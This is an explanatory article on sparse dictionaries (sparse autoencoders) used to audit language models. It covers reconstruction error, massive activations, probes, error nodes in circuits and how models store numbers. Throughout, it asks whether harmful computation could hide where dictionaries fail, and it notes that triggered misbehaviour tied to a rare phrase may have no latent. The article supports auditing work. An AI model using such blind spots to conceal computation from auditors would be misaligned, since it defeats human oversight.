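# What sparse dictionaries fail to show inside language models, and whether harmful computation could hide there

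## What does a sparse dictionary do, and what does it assume?

A sparse dictionary is a learned list of directions for describing a neural network's internal activity. At any moment, part of a large language model's state is a list of thousands of numbers, which are hard for a person to interpret individually. The dictionary approximates that list by adding together a few of its own entries. Many entries match recognisable subjects, such as a famous bridge or a security hole in code, so a person can learn something about what the model is processing. Safety auditors therefore use sparse dictionaries when they examine AI models for hidden goals and dangerous behaviour.

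The method works much better on some kinds of content than others. It is bad at breaking up numbers, a word's position in a text, the record of which attribute belongs to which person, and signals that are nearly always on. This raises the question of whether harmful computation could go on in the parts of a model that its dictionaries cover poorly.

### The vectors inside a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and passes the vector through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. Each part computes an update from the vector and adds it back to the vector.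 The running total at each token, carried from layer to layer, is called the residual stream. Its value at one token and one layer is an activation vector.

A dictionary describes the activation vectors at one place in the model. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained separate dictionaries on the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output of every layer in two small Qwen3 models. Most work that matters to auditors uses the residual stream.

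A model's activations are hard to read directly because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An observer who knows only that this neuron is active learns very little about the text.

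### Superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual explanation for such neurons. It starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model stores each concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of activation vectors. If a text is in French and mentions a dog, the activation vector is roughly some amount of the "French" direction plus some amount of the "dog" direction, plus the directions for any other features present.

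A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are *almost* at right angles. The superposition hypothesis holds that models use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more than *n* features. This causes interference, because when one feature is on, the features whose directions overlap with it look slightly on as well.

Elhage and colleagues observed this in tiny networks that had only two dimensions to represent five invented features. When the features were on most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

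Rarity matters because overlapping features interfere little unless they are active together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a case with three features in a plane, their directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, with strength 1, then measuring along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. Setting the negative readings to zero recovers the correct strengths exactly. But if all three are equally active, they cancel and the vector is zero, so no method of reading it can distinguish this case from one where no feature is active.

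Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give general bounds on the width a model needs for a linear readout to recover all its features to within a fixed error. If the model has *m* features, with at most *k* active at once, a width of order *k*² log *m* is enough, and they prove that the width can't be much smaller. Squaring the total number of features therefore only doubles this width, while doubling the number active at once roughly quadruples it.

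A linear readout of this kind is also the simplest tool an auditor has. A linear probe is a classifier or regression trained on labelled examples to read one known quantity from activation vectors. A successful probe shows that the information is there, though the model may not use it. However, a linear probe can do poorly even when the information is there. Shi and colleagues give the example of two independent on-or-off features stored in opposite directions along a single line. A linear readout never explains more than half the variance of either one. If each is on 1% of the time, a readout that also sets negative values to zero explains about 99%.

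### The sparse autoencoder

A probe needs a target. To find directions without one, researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with two steps. The encoder takes an activation vector **x** and computes how strongly each dictionary entry should be on. The decoder then adds up the entries in those amounts:

**z** = ReLU(*E***x** + **b**)

**x̂** = *D***z** + **c**

ReLU keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Each number in **z** is the activation of one latent, the name for a single entry of the dictionary, and each column of the matrix *D* is that latent's direction, scaled to length one. The vectors **b** and **c** are learned offsets. There are many more latents than dimensions in **x**. Training adjusts all of these quantities to make the following loss small, averaged over a great many tokens:

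loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … )

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error, the part of **x** that the approximation leaves out. The second term penalizes latent activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the network could copy its input through a dense, uninterpretable mixture of latents.

Later designs enforce sparsity differently. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, drop the sparsity penalty and keep only the *k* largest activations on each token (a "TopK" SAE). A "JumpReLU" SAE gives each latent a learned threshold and sets activations below it to zero.

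Two numbers summarise how well an SAE performs. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. The fraction of variance unexplained is the SAE's total squared error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation vector. A made-up two-dimensional dictionary illustrates both. It has three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder measures each activation vector along those directions and sets any value below 0.5 to zero.

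| Token | Activation vector | Active latents | Approximation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | first at 4 | (4, 0) | 0 |
| B | (1, 3) | first at 1, second at 3 | (1, 3) | 0 |
| C | (−3, −4) | third at 5 | (−3, −4) | 0 |
| D | (−2, 1) | second at 1 | (0, 1) | 4 |

Five activations over four tokens give an L0 of 1.25. The average vector is (0, 0), so guessing it every time would give a squared error of 16 + 10 + 25 + 5 = 56. The dictionary's squared error is 4, so the fraction of variance unexplained is 4/56, or about 7%.

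The dictionary reconstructs three of the tokens perfectly but misses four fifths of token D. An average over tokens can hide this kind of failure.

The dictionary also has suitable directions for token D, which it fails to reconstruct. Turning on the second latent at 3⅔ and the third at 3⅓ would reproduce (−2, 1) exactly. But the activations would then sum to 7 instead of 1, and with λ above ⅔ the exact version has the higher loss, so the training objective itself can favour discarding information.

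Real dictionaries are far larger. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes three dictionaries trained on activations from the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest dictionary had about 34 million latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token on average, and the approximation explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) calls the unexplained remainder "dark matter".

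A small error is not the goal in itself. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with an entry for every possible vector could reach zero error with one active latent per token, but would reveal no structure.

### How latents get their labels

Training produces directions without names. To name a latent, researchers run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages on which that latent is most active. With millions of latents, people can't read all these passages, so a second language model reads them and writes the labels. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic recipe. The labelling model gets passages with high activation and passages with low activation, and states what the high ones have in common. To score the label, a language model marks which of a further set of passages fit it, and researchers compare those marks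 with the real activations. For example, on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, one latent from a dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B has the GPT-4o-mini label "references to London and its related entities".

Researchers can also label a latent by the words it pushes the model towards. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes finding these words by comparing the latent's direction with the vectors the model uses to choose its next word. For instance, a latent active on a passage about cooking starch pushes towards "food" and "Foods".

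A readable label is decent evidence about when a latent is active, but much weaker evidence that the model itself uses that concept. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scores well because it covers every real activation, and the scoring hardly penalises it for all the other uses of "stop" on which the latent is inactive. A label can also fit strong activations better than weak ones. The strongest activations of Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge latent are almost all for the bridge itself, while its weaker ones include other bridges and tourist sights. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

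Peng and colleagues argue that a sparse dictionary can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe needs a known target. They concede that dictionaries do worse than simple baselines at detecting concepts someone has already named. But auditors searching for a hidden goal usually don't know what the goal is, which gives them a reason to use a dictionary even though they could train probes.

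### Three assumptions

Everything above works best when a model's contents have a particular form. As Shi and colleagues note, an SAE returns an approximation whether or not the contents have that form, so the user may not be able to tell from the output when an assumption fails.

The most basic assumption is that a concept is one direction. A latent has a single direction and can only vary in strength, but some quantities may need a plane or a curve. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that the standard training objective favours adding latents at directions in between, even where two along the axes of a plane would seem to be enough. For example, a vector of length 1 halfway between two perpendicular latents needs both at about 0.71, for a total penalty of about 1.41λ. A latent pointing straight at the vector reduces the penalty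 to λ. One quantity can therefore be spread over many latents, each covering a small range.

The dictionary also assumes that a concept is rarely active. The loss above penalizes a latent on every token where it is active, and in a TopK SAE an active latent takes up one of the *k* places. The model being studied has no such penalty or limit and, if anything, favors frequent features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes these as tending to receive cleaner directions, while rare features are packed into shared space. A signal present on every token may therefore be easy for the model to use even though the dictionary's training discourages representing it.

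The last assumption is that a latent means the same thing in every context. Elhage and colleagues call the underlying property decomposability, which means that a feature's meaning does not depend on the values of the other features. Suppose a dictionary has latents for Anna, Ben, Paris and Rome. Adding their four directions gives the same total for "Anna is in Paris and Ben is in Rome" as for "Anna is in Rome and Ben is in Paris". A model that can answer "Where is Anna?" must distinguish the two sentences somehow, but the four latents do not show how if each is only on or off.

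### Four fates of a piece of information

If a model reads a long email that ends with "Sam will bring Lee's dog to the Golden Gate Bridge at 4:40," its activation vectors near the end may contain many facts about the message, and a dictionary can treat each fact differently.

The place could be *isolated*, meaning that one latent or a few hold it. Templeton and colleagues found such a latent, and an auditor who looked at it would learn what the email mentions. The other examples here are hypothetical. The time could be *split* across several latents. One for afternoon hours, another for appointments and several more for ranges of minutes might together determine 4:40, though none of their labels mentions it. The model's position in the email could be *dense*, meaning that it is carried by latents that are active on much of all text. The passages that activate such a latent have little visible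 in common, so its label is likely to be vague or wrong. The fact that the dog is Lee's, not Sam's, could be *lost*, meaning that no latent carries it and it sits in the reconstruction error.

These fates come in degrees. A dictionary may keep the hour and lose the minutes.

An auditor needs to distinguish signals that are split across latents from signals that are lost. A split signal is still in the reconstruction **x̂**. In the table above, the two coordinates of token B add up to 4, and although neither active latent shows that number, combining them recovers it. The leftward component of token D is lost, because its true value is −2 but the approximation has 0, and the one active latent doesn't indicate that anything is missing. An auditor can check for loss by training one linear probe on the original vectors and another on the reconstructions. If both can recover the quantity, the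 dictionary has kept it in some form, or at least kept something correlated with it. If only the first can, the quantity is lost, at least to linear probes.

Split and lost signals also need different remedies. An auditor who reads latents one at a time may miss a split signal, but a better search over groups of latents could still find it, even in saved records of old activations. A lost signal can't be recovered from the latents, so the auditor has to examine the model's own activation vectors or the reconstruction error. These have no labels to browse, so the auditor usually needs some idea of what to look for.

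## How much do dictionaries leave out, and does the model use it?

Gao and colleagues tested how much bigger dictionaries reduce the information lost by training TopK dictionaries of many sizes on activations from GPT-4 and smaller models of the same design. Error fell predictably as they added latents, but a curve that levels off above zero fitted their results much better than one that falls towards zero.

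Their formula for GPT-4, for a dictionary with *n* latents of which *k* are active on each token, adds two terms:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln *k* − 0.017 ln *n* − 0.042 ln *k* ln *n*) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln *k*)

The error here is the fraction of variance unexplained, after rescaling every activation vector to the same length. Only the first term depends on the number of latents. With 64 active latents, the formula reduces to

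error ≈ 1.79 × *n*^(−0.192) + 0.188

One million latents would then leave about 31% of the variance unexplained, and 16 million would leave about 26%. Adding more latents would never bring the figure below about 19%. Doubling the number of latents active on each token to 128 lowers that minimum only to about 18%. The formula applies only when few latents are active, because reconstruction becomes trivial when there are nearly as many active latents as dimensions. Gao and colleagues also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

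The floor is extrapolated from finite dictionaries, so its exact height is uncertain. Gao and colleagues initially saw no clear reason for it to exist. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, with unstructured noise as the extreme case. An auditor loses little by ignoring the floor if it is mostly noise, but ignoring it is a much bigger problem if it contains things the model uses in its computation.

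### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues studied the error vectors themselves, using publicly released dictionaries for three models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens through the models and dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage, because dictionaries reconstruct early tokens unusually well. This left about 247,000 activation vectors. They fitted their predictions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

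Write **e** = **x** − **x̂** for the reconstruction error. Engels and colleagues first predicted its squared length from the activation vector, using a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates:

‖**e**‖² ≈ **a** · **x**

This simple formula explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in the size of the error, though it did worse in the first and last few layers. They then looked for a matrix *B* that predicts the whole error vector, direction included:

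**e** ≈ *B***x**

The best matrix explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. The share was smaller for dictionaries with more latents or more active latents per token. Engels and colleagues call the predicted part, *B***x**, the linear error and the remainder, **e** − *B***x**, the nonlinear error.

When a dictionary is missing a latent, a matrix can predict the resulting error. Suppose a dictionary has no latent for French, and the "French" direction is perpendicular to all the others. The error on every token then includes that token's French component, and a matrix that picks out this component predicts that part of the error perfectly. But if a latent stays off because its activation falls just below a threshold, or because 64 others are stronger, the error depends on which latents are active on that token, and no single matrix can reproduce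 it.

*B* does not seem to have been measuring only the shrinkage of the Gemma reconstructions, which were about 10% shorter than the original vectors. If it had been, its predictions would have pointed in nearly the same direction as **x**, with a cosine similarity (a measure of alignment) close to 1, but the actual value was about 0.5.

To see how each part changes with the size of the dictionary, Engels and colleagues calculated how much of the original variance remains after adding the linear error back to the reconstruction:

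FVU (nonlinear) = 1 − *R*²(**x**, **x̂** + *B***x**)

Here *R*² is the share of the variance in **x** that the sum in the brackets explains. In the middle layers of the two Gemma models, the nonlinear share stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, provided L0 stayed the same. Nearly all of the improvement from extra latents therefore came from reducing the linear part. In some other layers, the nonlinear share fell slightly.

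Larger dictionaries also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues compared pairs of dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 9B and predicted the larger dictionary's squared error on each token well by multiplying the smaller one's by a single constant. The prediction became less accurate as the gap in size widened, but remained good. An auditor can therefore use a small dictionary, which takes less compute, to find many of the passages that a larger one will also reconstruct badly.

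### What the two parts contain

Engels and colleagues propose three sources of error. Some concepts have no latent. Some of the activation vector may be dense, meaning that no small set of directions captures it. The dictionary also introduces mistakes on concepts it does have latents for, by activating those latents at the wrong strength or pointing them in slightly wrong directions. The researchers hypothesize that linear error comes mostly from the missing concepts and dense content, and nonlinear error mostly from the introduced mistakes.

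They needed vectors with known contents to check whether their method could tell these sources apart, so they used a dictionary's own reconstructions in place of real activations. They passed these back through the dictionary with some latents removed, adding noise to the input to imitate dense content and noise to the output to imitate introduced mistakes. The method's estimate of dense content had a correlation of 0.98 with the input noise, and its estimate of introduced mistakes had a correlation of 0.90 with the output noise. However, the method failed on artificial vectors built from random directions, so it depends on real features being arranged somewhat like a dictionary's latents.

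The tests on real errors were less clear-cut. Engels and colleagues took one Gemma 2 9B dictionary whose error divides about evenly into linear and nonlinear parts, and trained a new SAE on each. If linear error contains more undiscovered concepts, a new SAE should decompose it more easily. The SAE trained on linear error did only slightly better, leaving about 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for nonlinear error. Labels for its latents were also about five percentage points better at predicting when those latents were active than labels for the nonlinear part's latents.

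Another experiment doesn't fit the hypothesis well. Engels and colleagues replaced the SAE's encoder, which picks latents in a single quick step, with a slower search for the best combination, using the same directions and the same number of active latents. Total error fell by 3–5%, but nonlinear error hardly changed, so a poor choice of latents can't be its main source. The main source might be slightly wrong directions, or quantities that the model stores along a curve. An auditor can't yet safely dismiss nonlinear error as a by-product of the dictionary.

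### Concepts too rare to earn a latent

The missing concepts are easier to explain. Suppose a concept appears on a fraction *p* of tokens, with strength *s*, in a direction perpendicular to everything else. Without a latent for it, the dictionary makes a squared error of *s*² each time the concept appears, so adding a perfect latent reduces the average squared error by *p* × *s*².

If a common concept has strength 2 and appears on one token in a thousand, its latent reduces the average squared error by 0.004. A rare concept with strength 10 that appears on one token in ten million produces a far larger error when it occurs, but its latent reduces the average by only 0.00001. A second latent that merely refines the common concept may be a better use of the dictionary's space. If it removes 0.1 of squared error each time the concept appears, it reduces the average by 0.0001, ten times as much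 as the latent for the rare concept.

Real dictionaries seem to follow this pattern. Engels and colleagues cite Templeton and colleagues' finding that, within groups such as chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, how often a concept occurs predicts whether a dictionary learns it. Engels and colleagues also cite evidence that some of the extra latents in larger dictionaries represent new concepts, while others represent finer versions of old ones.

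The amount of training text also limits what a dictionary can learn. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained their dictionaries on five million tokens. A concept that appears once in ten million tokens would probably be missing from that text. The 40 billion tokens that Gao and colleagues used for their largest GPT-4 dictionary would contain about 4,000 examples of it.

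A dictionary's stated size can also mislead. Gao and colleagues report that only about 12 million of the 34 million latents in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary were active at least once in ten million tokens, and the rest were counted as dead. The dead latents were due more to problems in training than to the rarity of concepts, since Gao and colleagues reduced the dead share to 7% in their own 16-million-latent dictionary. But the test would also count many latents for extremely rare concepts as dead.

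Auditors who rely on a dictionary may miss harmful behavior that is rare. If a model behaves badly only after a particular trigger phrase, ordinary text may contain almost no examples of that phrase, and a dictionary trained on that text is unlikely to have a latent for it.

### How a tiny error can hide a large one

The most detailed recent error figures come from Delisle and Tan, who trained TopK dictionaries with 64 active latents on the middle layers of ten models. Some of these dictionaries left almost no variance unexplained, including those for Qwen-2.5-7B, which left only 0.04%.

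That figure is misleading because a few tokens in these models have enormous activations, which Delisle and Tan, following earlier work, call massive activations. These activations vary so much along one direction that it accounts for most of the variance in the layer. A dictionary that reconstructs that direction accurately scores very well, even if it reconstructs the rest poorly.

Let *w* be the dominant direction's share of the variance. Then

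total unexplained = *w* × (unexplained along it) + (1 − *w*) × (unexplained elsewhere)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, *w* accounts for 99.888% of the variance, and the dictionaries make almost no error along that direction, so the first term is close to zero. They miss 33% of the remaining 0.112%, which is about 0.04% of the total variance.

The table gives Delisle and Tan's results for six of the models. The last column shows how much worse each model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its real activations.

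| Model | Variance along the dominant direction | Total unexplained | Unexplained elsewhere | Rise in prediction loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 0.081 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 0.238 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 0.089 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% | 0.089 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 0.080 |

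Across the nine models with this breakdown, the dictionaries left unexplained between 11% and 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. These dictionaries are fairly small, with four latents per dimension of the activation vector, and a larger one trained on more text should explain more.

Delisle and Tan also tested dictionaries released by other groups. For Gemma Scope 2, which covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction was about twice the total unexplained share in the median case. For the dictionaries in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which cover Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, it was almost 99 times the total. However, the people who trained the Qwen-Scope dictionaries had removed extreme activations from the training data. When Delisle and Tan similarly dropped about 0.8% of activations at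 the layers they tested, the two shares nearly matched.

They nearly matched from the start for the dictionaries that Engels and colleagues studied, the original Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, so massive activations probably did little to distort the results on linear and nonlinear error. Rescaling each vector, as Gao and colleagues did, also removes most of the gap in GPT-2.

An auditor who reads that a dictionary explains 99% of the variance should therefore ask how much of that variance lies along one direction. The figures are also limited evidence about the most capable systems. Apart from GPT-4, the models measured are all small or medium-sized with public weights, and none of the studies cited here reports an error figure for a current frontier model.

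### What happens when the error is removed

A dictionary could leave out a fifth of the variance without harm if the model never used that fifth. The usual test is to replace the activation vectors at one layer with their reconstructions, run the remaining layers, and measure how much worse the model's predictions become.

The results of this test, in the last column of the table, show that the models use some of what the dictionaries leave out. They are given in nats, which reflect how much probability the model gives to the word that actually comes next. A rise of 0.08 nats means that this probability falls by about 8% on a typical token, and a rise of 0.238, the largest in Delisle and Tan's results, means a fall of about 21%.

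The size of a dictionary's error is a poor guide to how much the loss rises, at least when comparing models. The dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B miss a larger share of the variance outside the dominant direction than those for GPT-2, yet the loss rises by the same amount. The loss rises twice as much for Pythia-6.9B as for Qwen-2.5-7B, even though the Pythia dictionaries miss a somewhat smaller share.

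Researchers have often reported the same test on a more flattering scale, which compares the damage from inserting the dictionary with the damage from setting the activations to zero. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4 scores 98.2% on that scale. But setting the residual stream to zero damages the model so badly that even a poor dictionary scores well. Gao and colleagues prefer to measure how much compute it would take to train a model that predicts text as well as the one with the dictionary inserted. By that measure, GPT-4 with their dictionary performed like a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

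Engels and colleagues used the same replacement test to compare the importance of the two parts of the error, adding either the linear or the nonlinear part back to the reconstructions in Gemma 2 9B. Each part improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part perhaps helped slightly more than its size predicts. The nonlinear error, which extra latents barely reduce, therefore matters about as much as its size suggests.

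### Are dictionary errors worse than random ones?

In March 2024 Wes Gurnee reported a test of dictionary reconstructions of activation vectors in GPT-2 small. He compared each reconstruction with a random point at the same distance from the original vector. Substituting the reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than substituting the random point, so the effect of an error depended on more than its size. Gurnee called the errors pathological because they seemed to fall in just the directions to which the model is sensitive.

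Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, argue that Gurnee's comparison with random errors was unfair. The random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, but real activation vectors vary much more in some directions than in others. Most random errors therefore point in directions where activations vary little, and a model may well ignore them.

They tried two more realistic kinds of random error. For the first, they used the direction of the difference between two real activation vectors from unrelated places in the text. For the second, they did the same with artificial vectors that had the same average and pattern of variation as real ones. They left the vector being altered out of this calculation because earlier baselines had moved each vector towards another one, which partly erases the original and does extra damage.

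With these baselines, most of the gap disappeared. At layer 6, which Lee and Heimersheim studied most closely, dictionary errors and realistic random errors changed the model's predictions by nearly the same amount. The match was looser at other layers, and they say questions remain about why. Engels and colleagues say the effect disappears under the new baseline, which slightly overstates the layer-by-layer results.

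This is good news for dictionary training, because the errors no longer look unusually harmful. But it doesn't assure an auditor that they are harmless, because they do about as much damage as the new baseline, which does more damage than the old one. The errors behave like a shift in a direction the model normally uses, as one would expect if they contain ordinary information.

### Error terms in circuits

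Average loss shows that the missing part matters, but not what the model does with it. To study that, researchers can use a circuit, a map of which latents influence which others as the model performs a task. Because latents don't account for the whole activation vector, these maps usually include an error node at each layer that holds the reconstruction error. An error node can affect the answer just as a latent can, but it has no label.

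*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a preliminary report from a project at the AI Safety Camp research programme, studies one such circuit in Gemma 2 2B. The task is to choose the right verb after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the verb must agree with "girls". The researchers used a score called faithfulness, which is 1 when the altered model gives the correct verb as large an advantage over the wrong one as the full model does, and 0 when that advantage is no larger than it is with all the model's activations fixed at their averages.

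Replacing the error nodes for the residual stream at the last word with their average values, in all but the last two layers, reduced faithfulness to 0.13. A circuit of only labelled latents would therefore have left out something essential.

They then restored the normal activations of about 25 of the most important latents at layers 18 and 19, while keeping the error nodes fixed. Faithfulness rose to between 0.75 and 0.85. Much of the error nodes' influence therefore seems to pass through later latents. An auditor who looked only at layers 18 and 19 might see the result of the computation clearly but miss most of the steps that led to it.

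The researchers suggest that the errors hold intermediate steps of a calculation spread over several layers, which would be hard for an SAE trained on one layer to detect. They also consider whether the errors hold complete features that the dictionaries failed to learn, but they find it strange that about a dozen dictionaries in a row would miss such features. Verb agreement is very common in English, so rarity can't easily explain the omission.

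A reader suggested another explanation, that removing the error nodes may give the later layers unnatural inputs, and this alone could make them fail. But when the researchers copied in error nodes from a sentence that needed the other form of the verb, the model shifted towards that form, so the error nodes must contain some information about the particular sentence. The reader agreed that this result weakens the explanation, though both could be partly true.

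This result comes from one grammatical task in one small model, and the researchers kept only the prompts on which the model was confident. It shows that a reconstruction error can carry information a model needs, but not how often this happens.

### Do probes work better on latents or raw activations?

If dictionaries keep most of what matters, a classifier trained on their latents should do about as well as one trained on the model's activations. It might even do better, since each latent is supposed to correspond to a meaningful concept.

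In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, ranging from whether a headline appeared on the front page to whether one sentence logically implies another. They mainly used Gemma 2 9B, reading its activations at the last token of each text. For the dictionary version, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between "yes" and "no" examples and trained a linear probe on those. For comparison, they trained five standard kinds of classifier on the raw activations.

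One study tested whether probes trained on dictionary latents would help someone who already had the standard methods. For each task, the study chose the method that did best on validation data, then scored it on fresh examples. With plenty of training data, a dictionary probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including these probes among the options made average performance slightly worse. They also didn't help on average when training examples were scarce, when one answer was much more common than the other, or when some of the training labels were wrong.

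An earlier Anthropic study found a small advantage for latents. Kantamneni and colleagues got a similar result by letting the probes read every token in the text instead of only the last one. The dictionary probes then won on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. But the figure fell to 8.7% when the researchers also gave the raw-activation probes a better way of combining tokens.

A latent can seem right and still miss part of a concept, as in a task where the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent did this almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.64 on French translations of the same texts. The latent wasn't active on the French phrase at all, so its natural label, "mentions of living rooms", is too broad.

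One exception was a set of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical, where many of the labels turned out to be wrong. A single latent agreed with the corrected labels more often than a probe on the raw activations did. The probe had probably learned some of the mistakes in its training data, which a single latent was much less able to fit.

These results don't measure how much information dictionaries lose, because a dictionary probe uses at most 128 latents and may do badly when the information is split among hundreds of others. Dictionaries with more active latents per token did give better probes, while the total number of latents made little difference. This suggests that limiting the number of active latents makes a dictionary discard useful information, although allowing more of them may just make the same information easier for a probe to use.

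### Error by kind of content

None of the studies cited here breaks down reconstruction error by kind of content, such as numbers, positions or the binding of attributes to entities. Anders (2024), in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, complained that the field lacked good ways to measure which parts of activations dictionaries fail to reconstruct. Anders proposed running models on standard benchmarks with reconstructions inserted, to see which tasks they do worse on. That would narrow down the problem, but most tasks draw on several kinds of content.

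The overall share of variance a dictionary explains doesn't show which kinds of content it loses. Suppose the record of who owns what accounts for 1% of the variance at some layer. A dictionary could lose all of it and still explain 99%. A dictionary that leaves 20% unexplained might blur everything slightly, which an auditor could probably accept, or it might keep most content intact and lose a few kinds entirely. The evidence about numbers, positions and binding therefore has to come from case studies, each of which follows one kind of content through a few models.

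## Why do numbers and dates get split up?

Researchers know a fair amount about how models store numbers. A model has to distinguish 17 from 18 while representing them as close together. It does this by giving each number a position on several curves at once, but a latent can only vary in strength along a single direction.

### The number helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. They first compared GPT-J's activation vectors for different numbers just after the first layer. From 0 to 99, the vectors moved steadily in one direction as the number grew. They also contained patterns that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers.

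Kantamneni and Tegmark combined these patterns in a formula for the activation vector **h** of a number *a*:

**h**(*a*) ≈ *C* **b**(*a*)

Here **b**(*a*) is a list of nine numbers. It starts with *a*, followed by cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for each period *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix *C*, fitted to the model's activations, turns the list into a full activation vector.

As the number increases, the first entry traces a straight line, and each cosine and sine pair traces a circle, completing one turn every *T* steps. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, the shape of a corkscrew. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four circles a generalized helix. They included the period of 100 because its signal was strong and because people write numbers in base 10.

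The interpretability company Goodfire uses 17 as an example in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. The number is at position 1 on the period-2 circle, 2 on the period-5 circle, 7 on the period-10 circle and 17 on the period-100 circle. On the largest circle, 16, 17 and 18 are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise could make them hard to tell apart. On the period-2 circle, 17 is directly opposite both 16 and 18. Goodfire suggests that this is why models have the small circles as well as the large one, but calls the question open.

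To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activation vector at the first number of a sum with the helix formula's vector for another number. For example, if the sum is 23 + 45 and the new vector stands for 61, the model should start to favour 106. At the best layer of GPT-J, the helix vector raised the raw score of the new answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real vector for the new number and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. Removing the helix from the activation vector damaged addition about as much as removing the whole vector.

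On three other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than the nine directions along which the real vectors varied most. Models may therefore store more about numbers than the helix formula includes.

Even the part it does include is hard for a dictionary to represent. The sine with period 2 is zero for every whole number, which leaves eight entries that vary. None of the eight is nonzero for only one number, so a number has no single direction for a latent to match.

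### Digits and whole values

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, describe number vectors in terms of digits. They noticed that when Llama 3 8B adds several numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers have a single wrong digit. If the correct answer is 833, the model is more likely to produce 633 or 823 than 834.

A separate probe for each digit mapped an activation vector to a point on a circle with ten positions. On numbers not seen in training, the probes recovered every digit correctly 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes for most other bases scored below 20%, although base 5 reached about 70%. A probe that mapped the whole number to one circle with 2,000 positions was right less than 1% of the time.

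Levy and Geva also changed digits inside Llama. For example, while the model processed "375 + 0 =", they moved the tens digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time, depending on which digit they changed, and came close about half the time. A random guess would be right 0.1% of the time. The model evidently uses the digit circles, but it may also hold the number in another form or have passed it on before the change.

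The finding that whole values are nearly unreadable seems to conflict with *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies the input embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, which are the vectors a model assigns to these tokens before the first layer. A probe compares each embedding with a built-in table of sines and cosines at many periods and picks the number that fits best. In nearly all the models tested, the probe almost perfectly identified numbers that were missing from its own training data.

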